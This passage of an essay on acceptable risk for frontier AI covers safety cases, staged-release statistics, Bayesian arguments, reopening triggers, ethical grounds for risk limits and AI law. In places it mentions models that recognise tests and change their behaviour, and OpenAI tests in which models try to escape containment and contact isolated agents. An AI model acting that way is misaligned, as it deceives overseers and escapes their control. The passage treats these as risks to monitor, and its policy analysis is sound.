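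Ziosi and colleagues argue that safety cases, which were designed for mature technical systems, lose value when the risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence, because writing a case for safety harms their reasoning. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk during development. That is the ideal, but a team paid to build a case for release still has a reason to stop looking for problems.

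*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded") tries to connect the model to everything around it by linking four arguments, about ethical trade-offs, the wider system, AI models trained for one purpose, and general-purpose models. Habli and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model cannot cause a biological attack by itself, since someone must also want to do it and have the materials. A safety case for the biology model would therefore have to cover who gets access, what materials they can buy, and what the model can explain. Its developer could write the part of the case about the model, but other companies build many of the products in which people use it, and each of them would have to write the part about its own product.

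The most ambitious recent proposal, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), would require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This partly answers the complaint about starting too late. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

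A news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing training runs. The documents for a run must cover the model's alignment training, containment and monitoring. They must also address models that recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, because good test results from such a model may not carry over to ordinary use. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety argument, estimates the risk independently and presents both in a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run.

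Requiring dissent is a good remedy for the bias Greenblatt worries about, and one person's veto is harder to override than one person's objection. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and giving them vetoes leaves open how much risk should lead them to use one.

### Staged release as a criterion

Developers can also gather evidence by releasing a system gradually. Gradual release becomes a risk acceptance criterion if they cap exposure at each stage so that expected harm stays tolerable.

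Suppose a system has run for n hours without a serious event. The upper bound on the rate is 3/n per hour, so a further m hours could bring at most about 3m/n expected events. If the developer tolerates 0.01 expected events in the next stage, m can be at most n/300. After a million hours without a serious event, the developer may run the system for another 3,333 hours. Running it for ten million more hours would mean tolerating up to 30 expected events.

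Under this rule, total use grows by only a third of a percent at each stage, so it takes 209 stages to double. The tolerated events add up to about two over those stages, so a developer would also need a limit on the total. In practice, the first serious event would probably halt the release. Before the release starts, there are no clean hours and the rule sets the length of the next stage at zero, so someone has to accept the first exposure on other grounds.

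### What earlier evidence adds

People usually know something about a system before they operate it, and Bayesian methods combine that knowledge with the operating record. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) stresses that the resulting confidence is of a different kind from the 95% behind the 3/n rule. The 95% reflects how likely an unsafe system would have been to fail the test, whereas a Bayesian confidence is the probability that the system is safe enough, given the test and everything else the assessor believes.

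An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires the assessor to give a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify those probabilities. Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. In the version that Bishop and colleagues use, the assessor gives only the probability that the system has no dangerous fault. The calculation then uses the most pessimistic assumptions about everything else that are consistent with that probability and the system's failure-free record.

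This table shows how long the next stage can be if the developer wants a 99% chance of completing it without a serious event. Every row except the first comes from Bishop and colleagues, and the first applies the same formula to the n/300 rule.

| Prior probability of no dangerous fault | Longest next stage after n clean hours |
|---|---|
| 0.6% | n/300 |
| 53% | n/25 |
| 86% | n/5 |
| 96% | n |
| 99% | 10n |

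A test fleet can grow much faster when the prior evidence is good. With a looser requirement of a 90% chance of no accident, and 80% prior confidence, Bishop and colleagues would let a company run one test car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. They consider this valid only for an early test period.

The result also depends mostly on the prior. In the last row, the developer was 99% sure at the start and ends up 99% sure of a long clean run. If the next stage is as long as the record so far, the prior chance of a fault can be at most about four times the tolerated chance of an accident. A developer that tolerates only a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe in that stage must therefore start about 99.9996% sure that the system has no dangerous fault. Clean operation contributes only that factor of four, so nearly all the evidence against a catastrophe has to exist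 before release.

Bishop and colleagues think a substantial chance of no dangerous faults is plausible for a simple safety monitor in a mine or factory, but not for cars on ordinary roads. They also consider starting with confidence only that the failure rate is very low, not zero, which works over short periods. A frontier developer could hardly claim a 53% chance that nobody will ever get past its safeguards. It might be more confident that the model gives no useful help with a weapon even when the safeguards fail, if its tests support that.

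The calculation also measures stages by use, so a growing service completes them quickly. If use doubles every month, each new month brings about as much use as all earlier months combined. With a 96% prior, the developer could never approve more than about one month at a time, however long its clean record became.

Updates complicate this further, because a clean record comes from the version before the update. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later methods that carry evidence over to a new version, assuming the change is an improvement. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) does something similar when a vehicle moves to new surroundings. In its example, the assessor starts 80% confident in the vehicle and has good reason to think the new surroundings are less hazardous. After 200 clean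 scenarios there, confidence reaches 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old surroundings raises it to about 89.9%, and more evidence from the old surroundings would add little.

For frontier developers, each stage from training to release is usually more dangerous than the last. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. During training, it relies heavily on isolating the model, which has no live internet access. After release, it depends more on the model's own good behaviour. A clean record in isolation is therefore weak evidence about how safe a model is with internet access, so reviewers also need evidence about the protections that the next stage will rely on.

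### When staging fails

Staged release works only if the developer can stop people from using the model, which it cannot do after publishing the weights. It also cannot limit how many hours people run the model, so it cannot enforce a cap of n/300. It could stage the release of a hosted version first, but the record from that release would not cover what people can do once they can retrain the model and remove its safeguards.

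Staging also fails for rare catastrophes, because a few years without incident are very weak evidence about a risk of one in a million a year, and the first incident might be the catastrophe itself. And harm can take longer to appear than a stage lasts.

Early users may also differ from later ones. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict winter driving, or a single test car to represent every region where a fleet will drive. Fifty vetted laboratories are an even worse sample of the public, because the developer chose them for being unlikely to carry out an attack.

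Other hazards appear only when AI systems are used at scale. One AI agent's good behaviour in a test does not show what a thousand agents will do when they can exchange messages, or what will happen when millions of people rely on the same model for the same advice. Developers can test for some of these hazards in advance. OpenAI, for example, has teams of its strongest models try to escape containment and contact agents they should be isolated from. But a test with ten agents may miss behaviour that appears only with a thousand.

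Staged release works best for harms that are frequent, quick to appear, easy to notice and limited in size, such as dangerous medical advice. A developer can learn a lot about these harms from a small release, while the total harm is still small.

### When to reopen the decision

After release, a developer should reopen its decision when it learns something that would have led it to decide differently. It can specify in advance what most of these findings would be, and signatories to the EU Code already have to state the conditions under which their justification would no longer hold.

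One trigger is a failure that comes too early. Suppose the developer accepted a system on the claim that serious failures happen at most once in 10 million hours. If the claim is true, the chance of a failure in the first 100,000 hours is no more than 1%, so a failure that early is strong evidence against it. The chance rises to as much as 10% over the first million hours and about 50% over the first seven million. A failure after seven million hours would therefore be compatible with the claim, although the developer should still find out what caused it.

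For catastrophic hazards, the trigger for reassessing a model needs to be based on smaller events. Suppose a safety case assumes that attackers get past the safeguards in at most 1 of every 1,000 attempts. The developer examines 1,000 attempts and finds that four succeeded. If the assumption were true, the chance of four or more successes would be only about 2%. A developer that had set the trigger at four would have to reassess the model, even if none of the four had led to any harm. Without a number set in advance, the developer could easily treat each success as a separate bug, fix it and carry on.

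Some discoveries should reopen the decision even if they occur only once, including a new ability, a method that defeats two safeguards believed to be independent, and evidence that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. According to 卜, OpenAI's September guidelines require a plan for immediately pausing every affected training run if a new problem could invalidate the safety case.

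A monitoring failure should count too, because an absence of incidents is evidence only if someone would have noticed them. OpenAI has a similar rule for training and testing. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI expects staff to pause the training or testing when an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The September guidelines also call for runs to pause automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

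A public service is harder to pause, since customers may depend on it and false alarms would disrupt them. A developer watching 100 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given month, should expect about five false alarms a month. It could respond to an alarm in steps, first restricting the affected ability or limiting it to vetted users, then investigating, and withdrawing the model if it can't restore the case for safety. Reopening the release decision need not mean reversing it, but the developer should have to justify the release again, and critics shouldn't have to prove that the model is dangerous.

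After a repair, the developer should restart its count of hours without failure and return to an earlier stage of release, unless it can show that the repair made nothing else worse. Bishop and colleagues caution that repairs to machine learning systems may not steadily reduce the failure rate, and might only make it go up and down.

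## Who may set the acceptable level, and on what grounds

Testing can show whether a model meets a limit on risk, but not whether the limit is set at the right level. People have tried to justify limits by looking at the risks the public already runs, asking people what they would accept, weighing costs against benefits, and considering the rights of those exposed.

### Risks people already run

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, proposed working out society's preferences from accident statistics, an approach called revealed preference. He reasoned that if people keep driving and flying at a known death rate, they have in effect accepted that rate in return for the benefits.

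Otway and Cohen (1975) list Starr's three main results in *Revealed Preferences*. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. People seemed to judge other risks against the death rate from disease. The acceptable risk seemed to rise roughly with the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could be eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable.

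Otway and Cohen fitted new curves to the same data and got very different numbers. Risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and to about the sixth power for involuntary ones. The involuntary curve was fitted to only three points (cars, airliners and electricity). They had left out Starr's fourth point, natural hazards, because he had assigned it no benefit and placed it arbitrarily on the graph. The two new curves also crossed, so no single number described how much more risk people accept when it is voluntary.

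Starr's results also depended on how he valued the benefits. He put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per American a year, but Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gave no more than about $100. Under the cube rule, that difference changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, as much as the gap he reported between voluntary and involuntary risks.

Otway and Cohen still thought that choice and personal control play an important part in whether people accept a risk. Their view gives some support to regulators who set stricter limits for imposed risks, but it doesn't support any particular figure for how much stricter those limits should be. Britain's limit for the public is ten times as strict as its limit for workers, which is far less than 1,000 times.

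The main problem with revealed preference is that people often put up with risks they don't know about or can't avoid, and better data would not fix this. For decades, drivers burned leaded petrol, and most of the people who breathed the fumes did not know how harmful they were. Under Starr's method, those people would count as having accepted the risk.

### Risks people say they would accept

In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants also judged how much safer each one would have to become before its risk was acceptable, or how much riskier it could be and still be acceptable.

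The participants thought that most of the current risks were too high, which casts doubt on Starr's assumption that people have accepted the risks they live with. The risks they perceived were also only weakly related to the benefits they perceived. But after the researchers adjusted each risk to the level the participants would accept, the more beneficial activities had higher acceptable risks. How much higher depended largely on how much people dreaded the hazard and how uncertain or unfamiliar it seemed.

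The group was too small and unusual to represent the country. But when other researchers repeated the study almost 40 years later with a more diverse group of Americans, they found nearly the same ranking of risks and the same two factors, though dread had become more influential. So these judgments of risk seem fairly stable.

Survey respondents don't have to pay for the extra safety they ask for, though. *Risk Within Reason* warns that people exposed to a risk are likely to demand extravagant protection when they don't share the cost of reducing it. It also argues that society gives too much weight to dramatic but improbable dangers and to new technologies whose risks are hard to estimate, and too little to the risks from cars and diet. If these claims are right, a limit based on a survey could divert money from measures that would save more lives.

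This criticism is less convincing for risks that nobody can estimate well. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that, for a non-expert, most of the risk may come from the possibility that the experts are wrong. Someone who still worries after hearing an expert put a danger at one in a billion may be making roughly the correction that Ord and colleagues recommend for the chance that a safety argument is flawed.

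Fischhoff and colleagues also came to doubt that a risk can be judged acceptable on its own. Their 1981 book, *Acceptable Risk*, argued that people accept options that carry risks, not the risks themselves. A patient may sensibly agree to an operation with a 1% chance of death if the disease is worse, and refuse the same operation if a pill would work as well. So nobody can say whether a 1% risk is acceptable without knowing the alternatives. This is a serious problem for any fixed limit, and a reason to distrust surveys that describe a risk without saying what people would have to give up to avoid it.

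### Weighing costs and benefits

In cost-benefit analysis, an analyst compares options by putting a money value on all the effects of each, including deaths, and recommends the one with the largest net benefit. The method counts the people a medicine would have saved if it hadn't been delayed, as well as those it might kill if released too soon. It also makes it harder to spend a fortune preventing one death while ignoring cheap ways to prevent others.

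Ziosi and colleagues consider the method poorly suited to frontier AI because it works badly under great uncertainty and for harms that nobody can quantify. A more basic objection is that it adds up gains and losses without regard to who gets them. A project that makes one group $10 billion richer and imposes $9 billion worth of risk on another passes, even if the second group gets nothing.

Defenders reply that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, and that over many such decisions almost everyone gains overall. This is a fair defence of a road-building programme, in which someone who loses from one road will probably gain from the next. It doesn't work for a catastrophe, because the losers may not be alive to benefit from later decisions, and in practice the winners rarely compensate the losers.

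### Consent and fair shares

In a 2003 paper, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued that everyone has a moral right not to be exposed to risk by others. He held that this right is overridden if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

The right not to be put at risk must have exceptions, because nearly everything people do puts somebody at risk. If drivers needed every pedestrian's consent, a single pedestrian could stop all driving by refusing. Driving can meet Hansson's condition without unanimous consent, because the people a driver endangers also benefit from living in a society with cars, and may endanger others when they drive. A factory that pollutes a poor neighbourhood and sells its products elsewhere would probably not meet the condition, however large its profits.

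This approach explains better than the others why people object to imposed risks, but it is hard to apply. Steigleder observes in *Risk and Rights* that attempts to determine which risks are compatible with people's rights remain philosophical sketches. The result also depends heavily on how widely someone defines the "system". The neighbours lose if it includes only the factory, but if it includes the whole modern economy, they almost certainly gain compared with life without it. The factory's owner could use that gain to excuse nearly anything. Hansson requires the system to be equitable in order to prevent this, but people disagree about what is equitable at least as much as about risk.

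### One model judged on all four grounds

Suppose a model gives each of its 100 million users $200 worth of benefit a year, and adds a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people, about a tenth of the world's population. (All the figures are invented.) The model therefore adds 1 in 10 million to the average person's yearly risk of death.

The model easily meets a revealed-preference standard for individual risk, since Americans keep driving despite about a 1 in 8,500 chance of dying on the roads each year. But nobody's past behaviour shows that they accept the chance of a single event that kills 800 million people. The risk is also involuntary, even for people who choose to use the model, because they would face almost exactly the same danger if they cancelled their subscriptions.

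The result of a cost-benefit analysis depends on which options are compared. Suppose the developer could also release a restricted version that keeps 90% of the benefit and carries a tenth of the risk. Suppose also that an analyst counts each death as a $10 million loss, close to the figure US agencies use.

| Option | Yearly benefit | Expected deaths a year | Value of those deaths | Net benefit |
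|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | $0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Restricted release | $18 billion | 80 | $0.8 billion | $17.2 billion |
| Full release | $20 billion | 800 | $8 billion | $12 billion |

Full release looks better than withholding the model but worse than the restricted release. A developer that had not listed the restricted release as an option would have approved the full one. The result also depends on the probability of catastrophe. If it were 1 in 100,000, full release would mean a net loss of $60 billion, while the restricted release would still bring a net gain of $10 billion.

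Expressed preference gives no fixed answer, because people's responses would probably depend on whether they saw only the risk or the full table. Many would say no if asked whether a company may take a one-in-a-million chance of killing 800 million people. If they saw the table, some might choose the restricted release, and others might still refuse on principle.

The model does worst on Hansson's test. Almost 99% of the world's people don't use it, and a farmer with no internet access bears the same risk as a user. That exposure doesn't work to the farmer's advantage unless the farmer benefits indirectly, for instance from a medicine that the model helps develop. In principle, the users could compensate everyone exposed. At $10 million per death, a 1 in 10 million risk is worth $1 a year, so compensating everyone on Earth would cost $8 billion, or $80 of each user's $200. Cost-benefit analysis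 requires only that the users could pay this and still be better off, whereas Hansson's condition requires that the farmer actually benefit.

The restricted version does better than full release on every ground, which is a stronger reason to prefer it than any single ground could provide. It might still fail Hansson's test, since the farmer would bear less risk but get no more benefit in return.

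### The case against fixed limits

Some risk researchers think that setting a limit in advance is itself a mistake. Norway requires offshore oil operators to define their own acceptance criteria for major accidents. In a 2005 paper, the Norwegian researchers Terje Aven and Jan Erik Vinnem argued that such criteria lead companies to focus on meeting the limit and neglect the search for better safety measures. They also thought that risk estimates were too imprecise to compare mechanically with a limit.

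Suppose a platform has a limit of one major accident in 10,000 years, and its engineers calculate a risk of 0.9 in 10,000. The company can stop there, even though a new valve might halve the risk for very little money. If the engineers calculate 1.1 in 10,000, they can look for assumptions that bring the figure below 1, which may be cheaper than making the platform safer.

The usual argument for a limit is that without one, people can talk themselves into accepting any result. NASA's managers did something like this with the space shuttle. Hot gas was not supposed to erode the seals in its booster rockets, but after several flights returned safely despite such erosion, the managers came to treat it as an acceptable risk. *Challenger* was lost in 1986 when a seal failed completely.

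Each side describes a real failure, and a company can guard against both by setting a limit before testing and applying ALARP below it, as British regulators do. The cheap valve would then still be compulsory. Engineers could still adjust their assumptions, so someone outside the company has to check the estimate.

Aven's criticism also applies less strongly to frontier AI than to oil platforms. He worried about companies that treat meeting a numerical limit as sufficient. Frontier developers have no such limits for catastrophic harm, so for now they are much closer to making NASA's mistake.

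### What the law leaves to the developer

Recent AI laws and agreements require companies to have a process for dealing with serious risks, but none of those discussed below states how much risk is acceptable.

| Instrument | What it requires | Who sets the level | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9(5) | The residual risk of a high-risk system must be "judged to be acceptable" | The provider, with guidance from standards | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
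| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk | The developer | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Large developers must publish and follow a similar framework | The developer | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Companies define thresholds for intolerable risk and promise to stay below them | The developer, with outside input | Voluntary |
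| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | No level among these terms | Voluntary |

The EU AI Act does not specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable. It makes providers responsible for compliance and lets most of them assess their own systems, so in practice they make the first judgement. Teichmann notes in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that the Act gives no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias or loss of privacy. It leaves design choices to developers, and leaves standards bodies and regulators to work out acceptable levels over time. For now, the draft European standard sets no level and refers providers to their own criteria.

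Teichmann sensibly interprets Article 9 as an ALARP duty, but the text requires risk reduction "as far as technically feasible" through design and does not mention cost. A strict regulator could use that wording to demand more than ALARP does. Article 9 also covers only high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and not general-purpose models as such. The developer with the worrying biology results would come under the separate duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and the EU Code also lets the company set the acceptable level of that risk.

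California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Like OpenAI's definition of severe harm, this definition sets a severity but not an acceptable probability. A developer must describe its thresholds and how it applies safeguards in a framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million per violation if the developer breaks it. That gives the developer's promises some legal force, but the developer may rewrite them as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer with lax criteria could therefore comply more easily than one with strict criteria.

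New York nearly went further. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". This was an acceptance criterion, although a vague one, and officials and courts would ultimately have decided what was unreasonable. Later amendments removed the prohibition and brought the Act close to California's. Developers could fairly complain that they wouldn't have known in advance what a court would consider unreasonable, but car makers and surgeons manage to work under the same kind of standard.

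The Seoul commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in May 2024, are worded more strictly. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. They also agreed to set those thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". Nobody can enforce the promise, and Anthropic, one of the signatories, has since dropped the similar promise in its own policy.

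Governments at the same summit set a goal of identifying thresholds for severe risk. Jackson and colleagues found in January 2026 that no authoritative and generally accepted set existed and that most thresholds for cyber attacks were in companies' own frameworks. These thresholds vary widely. Magic, a developer of coding models, would count a model as critical if it cut an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold. Microsoft's threshold is a "meaningful" improvement in a low-skilled attacker's ability to exploit major vulnerabilities. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledge the risk but had set no threshold. The same model could therefore need extra safeguards before release at one company but not at another.

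Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026 (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The external auditor could be a useful check on whether a company follows its own rules. But an auditor needs a standard, and for acceptable risk that would again be the company's own.

### What the public would accept

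Surveys show strong public support for caution about AI, but most do not ask how much risk is acceptable. In spring 2025 Gallup asked just over 3,000 American adults whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, or to develop AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. About 80% preferred to keep the rules. The question mentioned a drawback of keeping them, but only in mild terms ("more slowly"). Support might have been lower if Gallup had said that some medicines would arrive years later.

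The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults later that year. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The 64% combines people who would never allow the technology with people who might allow it next year if the proof were good enough. The figure also doesn't show what respondents would count as proof. Someone who wants AI "proven safe" might accept a risk of one in a million, or might accept no risk at all.

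In a survey of 499 people published in 2019, Peng Liu and colleagues described traffic with various death rates and asked whether the risk was acceptable. Some respondents judged self-driving cars and others judged human-driven ones. The self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe to be equally acceptable. About half of the respondents wanted a risk roughly a hundred times lower than the existing one.

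Waymo's best estimate is 85% fewer serious-injury crashes, which makes its cars nearly seven times as safe by that measure. That would meet the first of these standards if the standard also applied to serious injuries. The lower end of the interval, 39% fewer, would not, and even the best estimate falls far short of a hundredfold reduction. The survey suggests that people want machines to be safer than humans, not just as safe, but it doesn't show that they would refuse to ride in anything less safe than they asked for.

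These results don't carry over easily to catastrophes. People know what a road accident is and have some idea how often one happens, but few have had to think about the difference between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of mass death. Their answers would probably change with the wording of the question. Researchers could get better answers by giving a representative group of people several days, opposing experts and a realistic list of options, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do. Ziosi and colleagues report proposals for similar panels, with members from different affected groups.

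### Developers as judges of their own risk

The best argument for letting developers set the criteria is that they know their models best. They have the test results and see how users get around the safeguards. They can also revise a threshold in weeks, whereas a legislature might need years to correct a bad one.

However, this knowledge is mainly relevant to whether a model meets a limit, and it gives developers no special authority on how much danger other people should have to live with. Some standard business methods don't address that question. Ziosi and colleagues mention "risk bearing capacity", a technique for working out how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability or goals. This makes sense for a company deciding whether to build a warehouse, but a catastrophe caused by a frontier model could harm the public far more than the company.

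In 2012, Eirik Abrahamsen and Aven argued that the authorities should set the risk acceptance criteria for Norwegian oil companies. They reasoned that an operator acting in its own interest will choose looser criteria than society would, because it doesn't bear all the losses from an accident.

For frontier AI, the difference could be enormous. Suppose the developer of the invented model with 100 million users expects $1 billion in profit from full release and would lose its entire $50 billion value in a catastrophe. It would gain on average if the probability of catastrophe were below 1 in 50. Society would gain $20 billion from full release, but a catastrophe would kill 800 million people, a loss of $8 quadrillion at $10 million per death. For society, full release is therefore better than withholding the model only if the probability is below 2.5 in a million. The company's limit is 8,000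 times as high, even if the company is honest and knows its model perfectly.

A developer's managers could die in a pandemic too, which probably makes them more careful than the calculation suggests. But they face about the same personal risk as the farmer without internet access and stand to gain far more from the release.

Governments are not impartial either. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and critics doubted it could do both properly. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave its regulatory role to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A government that wants its companies to lead in AI has the same conflict, and might set a looser limit than some of those companies would choose. An agency with no duty to promote the industry would be a better judge, though it would need access to the developers' evidence and enough experts to understand it.

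Such an agency could set the limit on harm and let developers propose how to meet it, where their knowledge is most useful. Setting the limit could take a long time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its safety goals in 1986, seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island. Until an agency set a limit for AI, developers would still be deciding how much risk is acceptable. They could at least publish the probability of catastrophe they are willing to accept, so that voters and legislators could reject a specific figure.

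Even a good national regulator would represent only some of the people at risk. If the United States set the limit for its own developers, about 96% of the world's population would be exposed to the risk without having a vote on it. Other governments could ban the sale of a model in their countries, but that would deprive their citizens of its benefits and do little to protect them from a pandemic that started elsewhere. The Seoul commitments call for companies to align their thresholds with relevant international agreements, but governments have not yet agreed on a limit for catastrophic AI risk.
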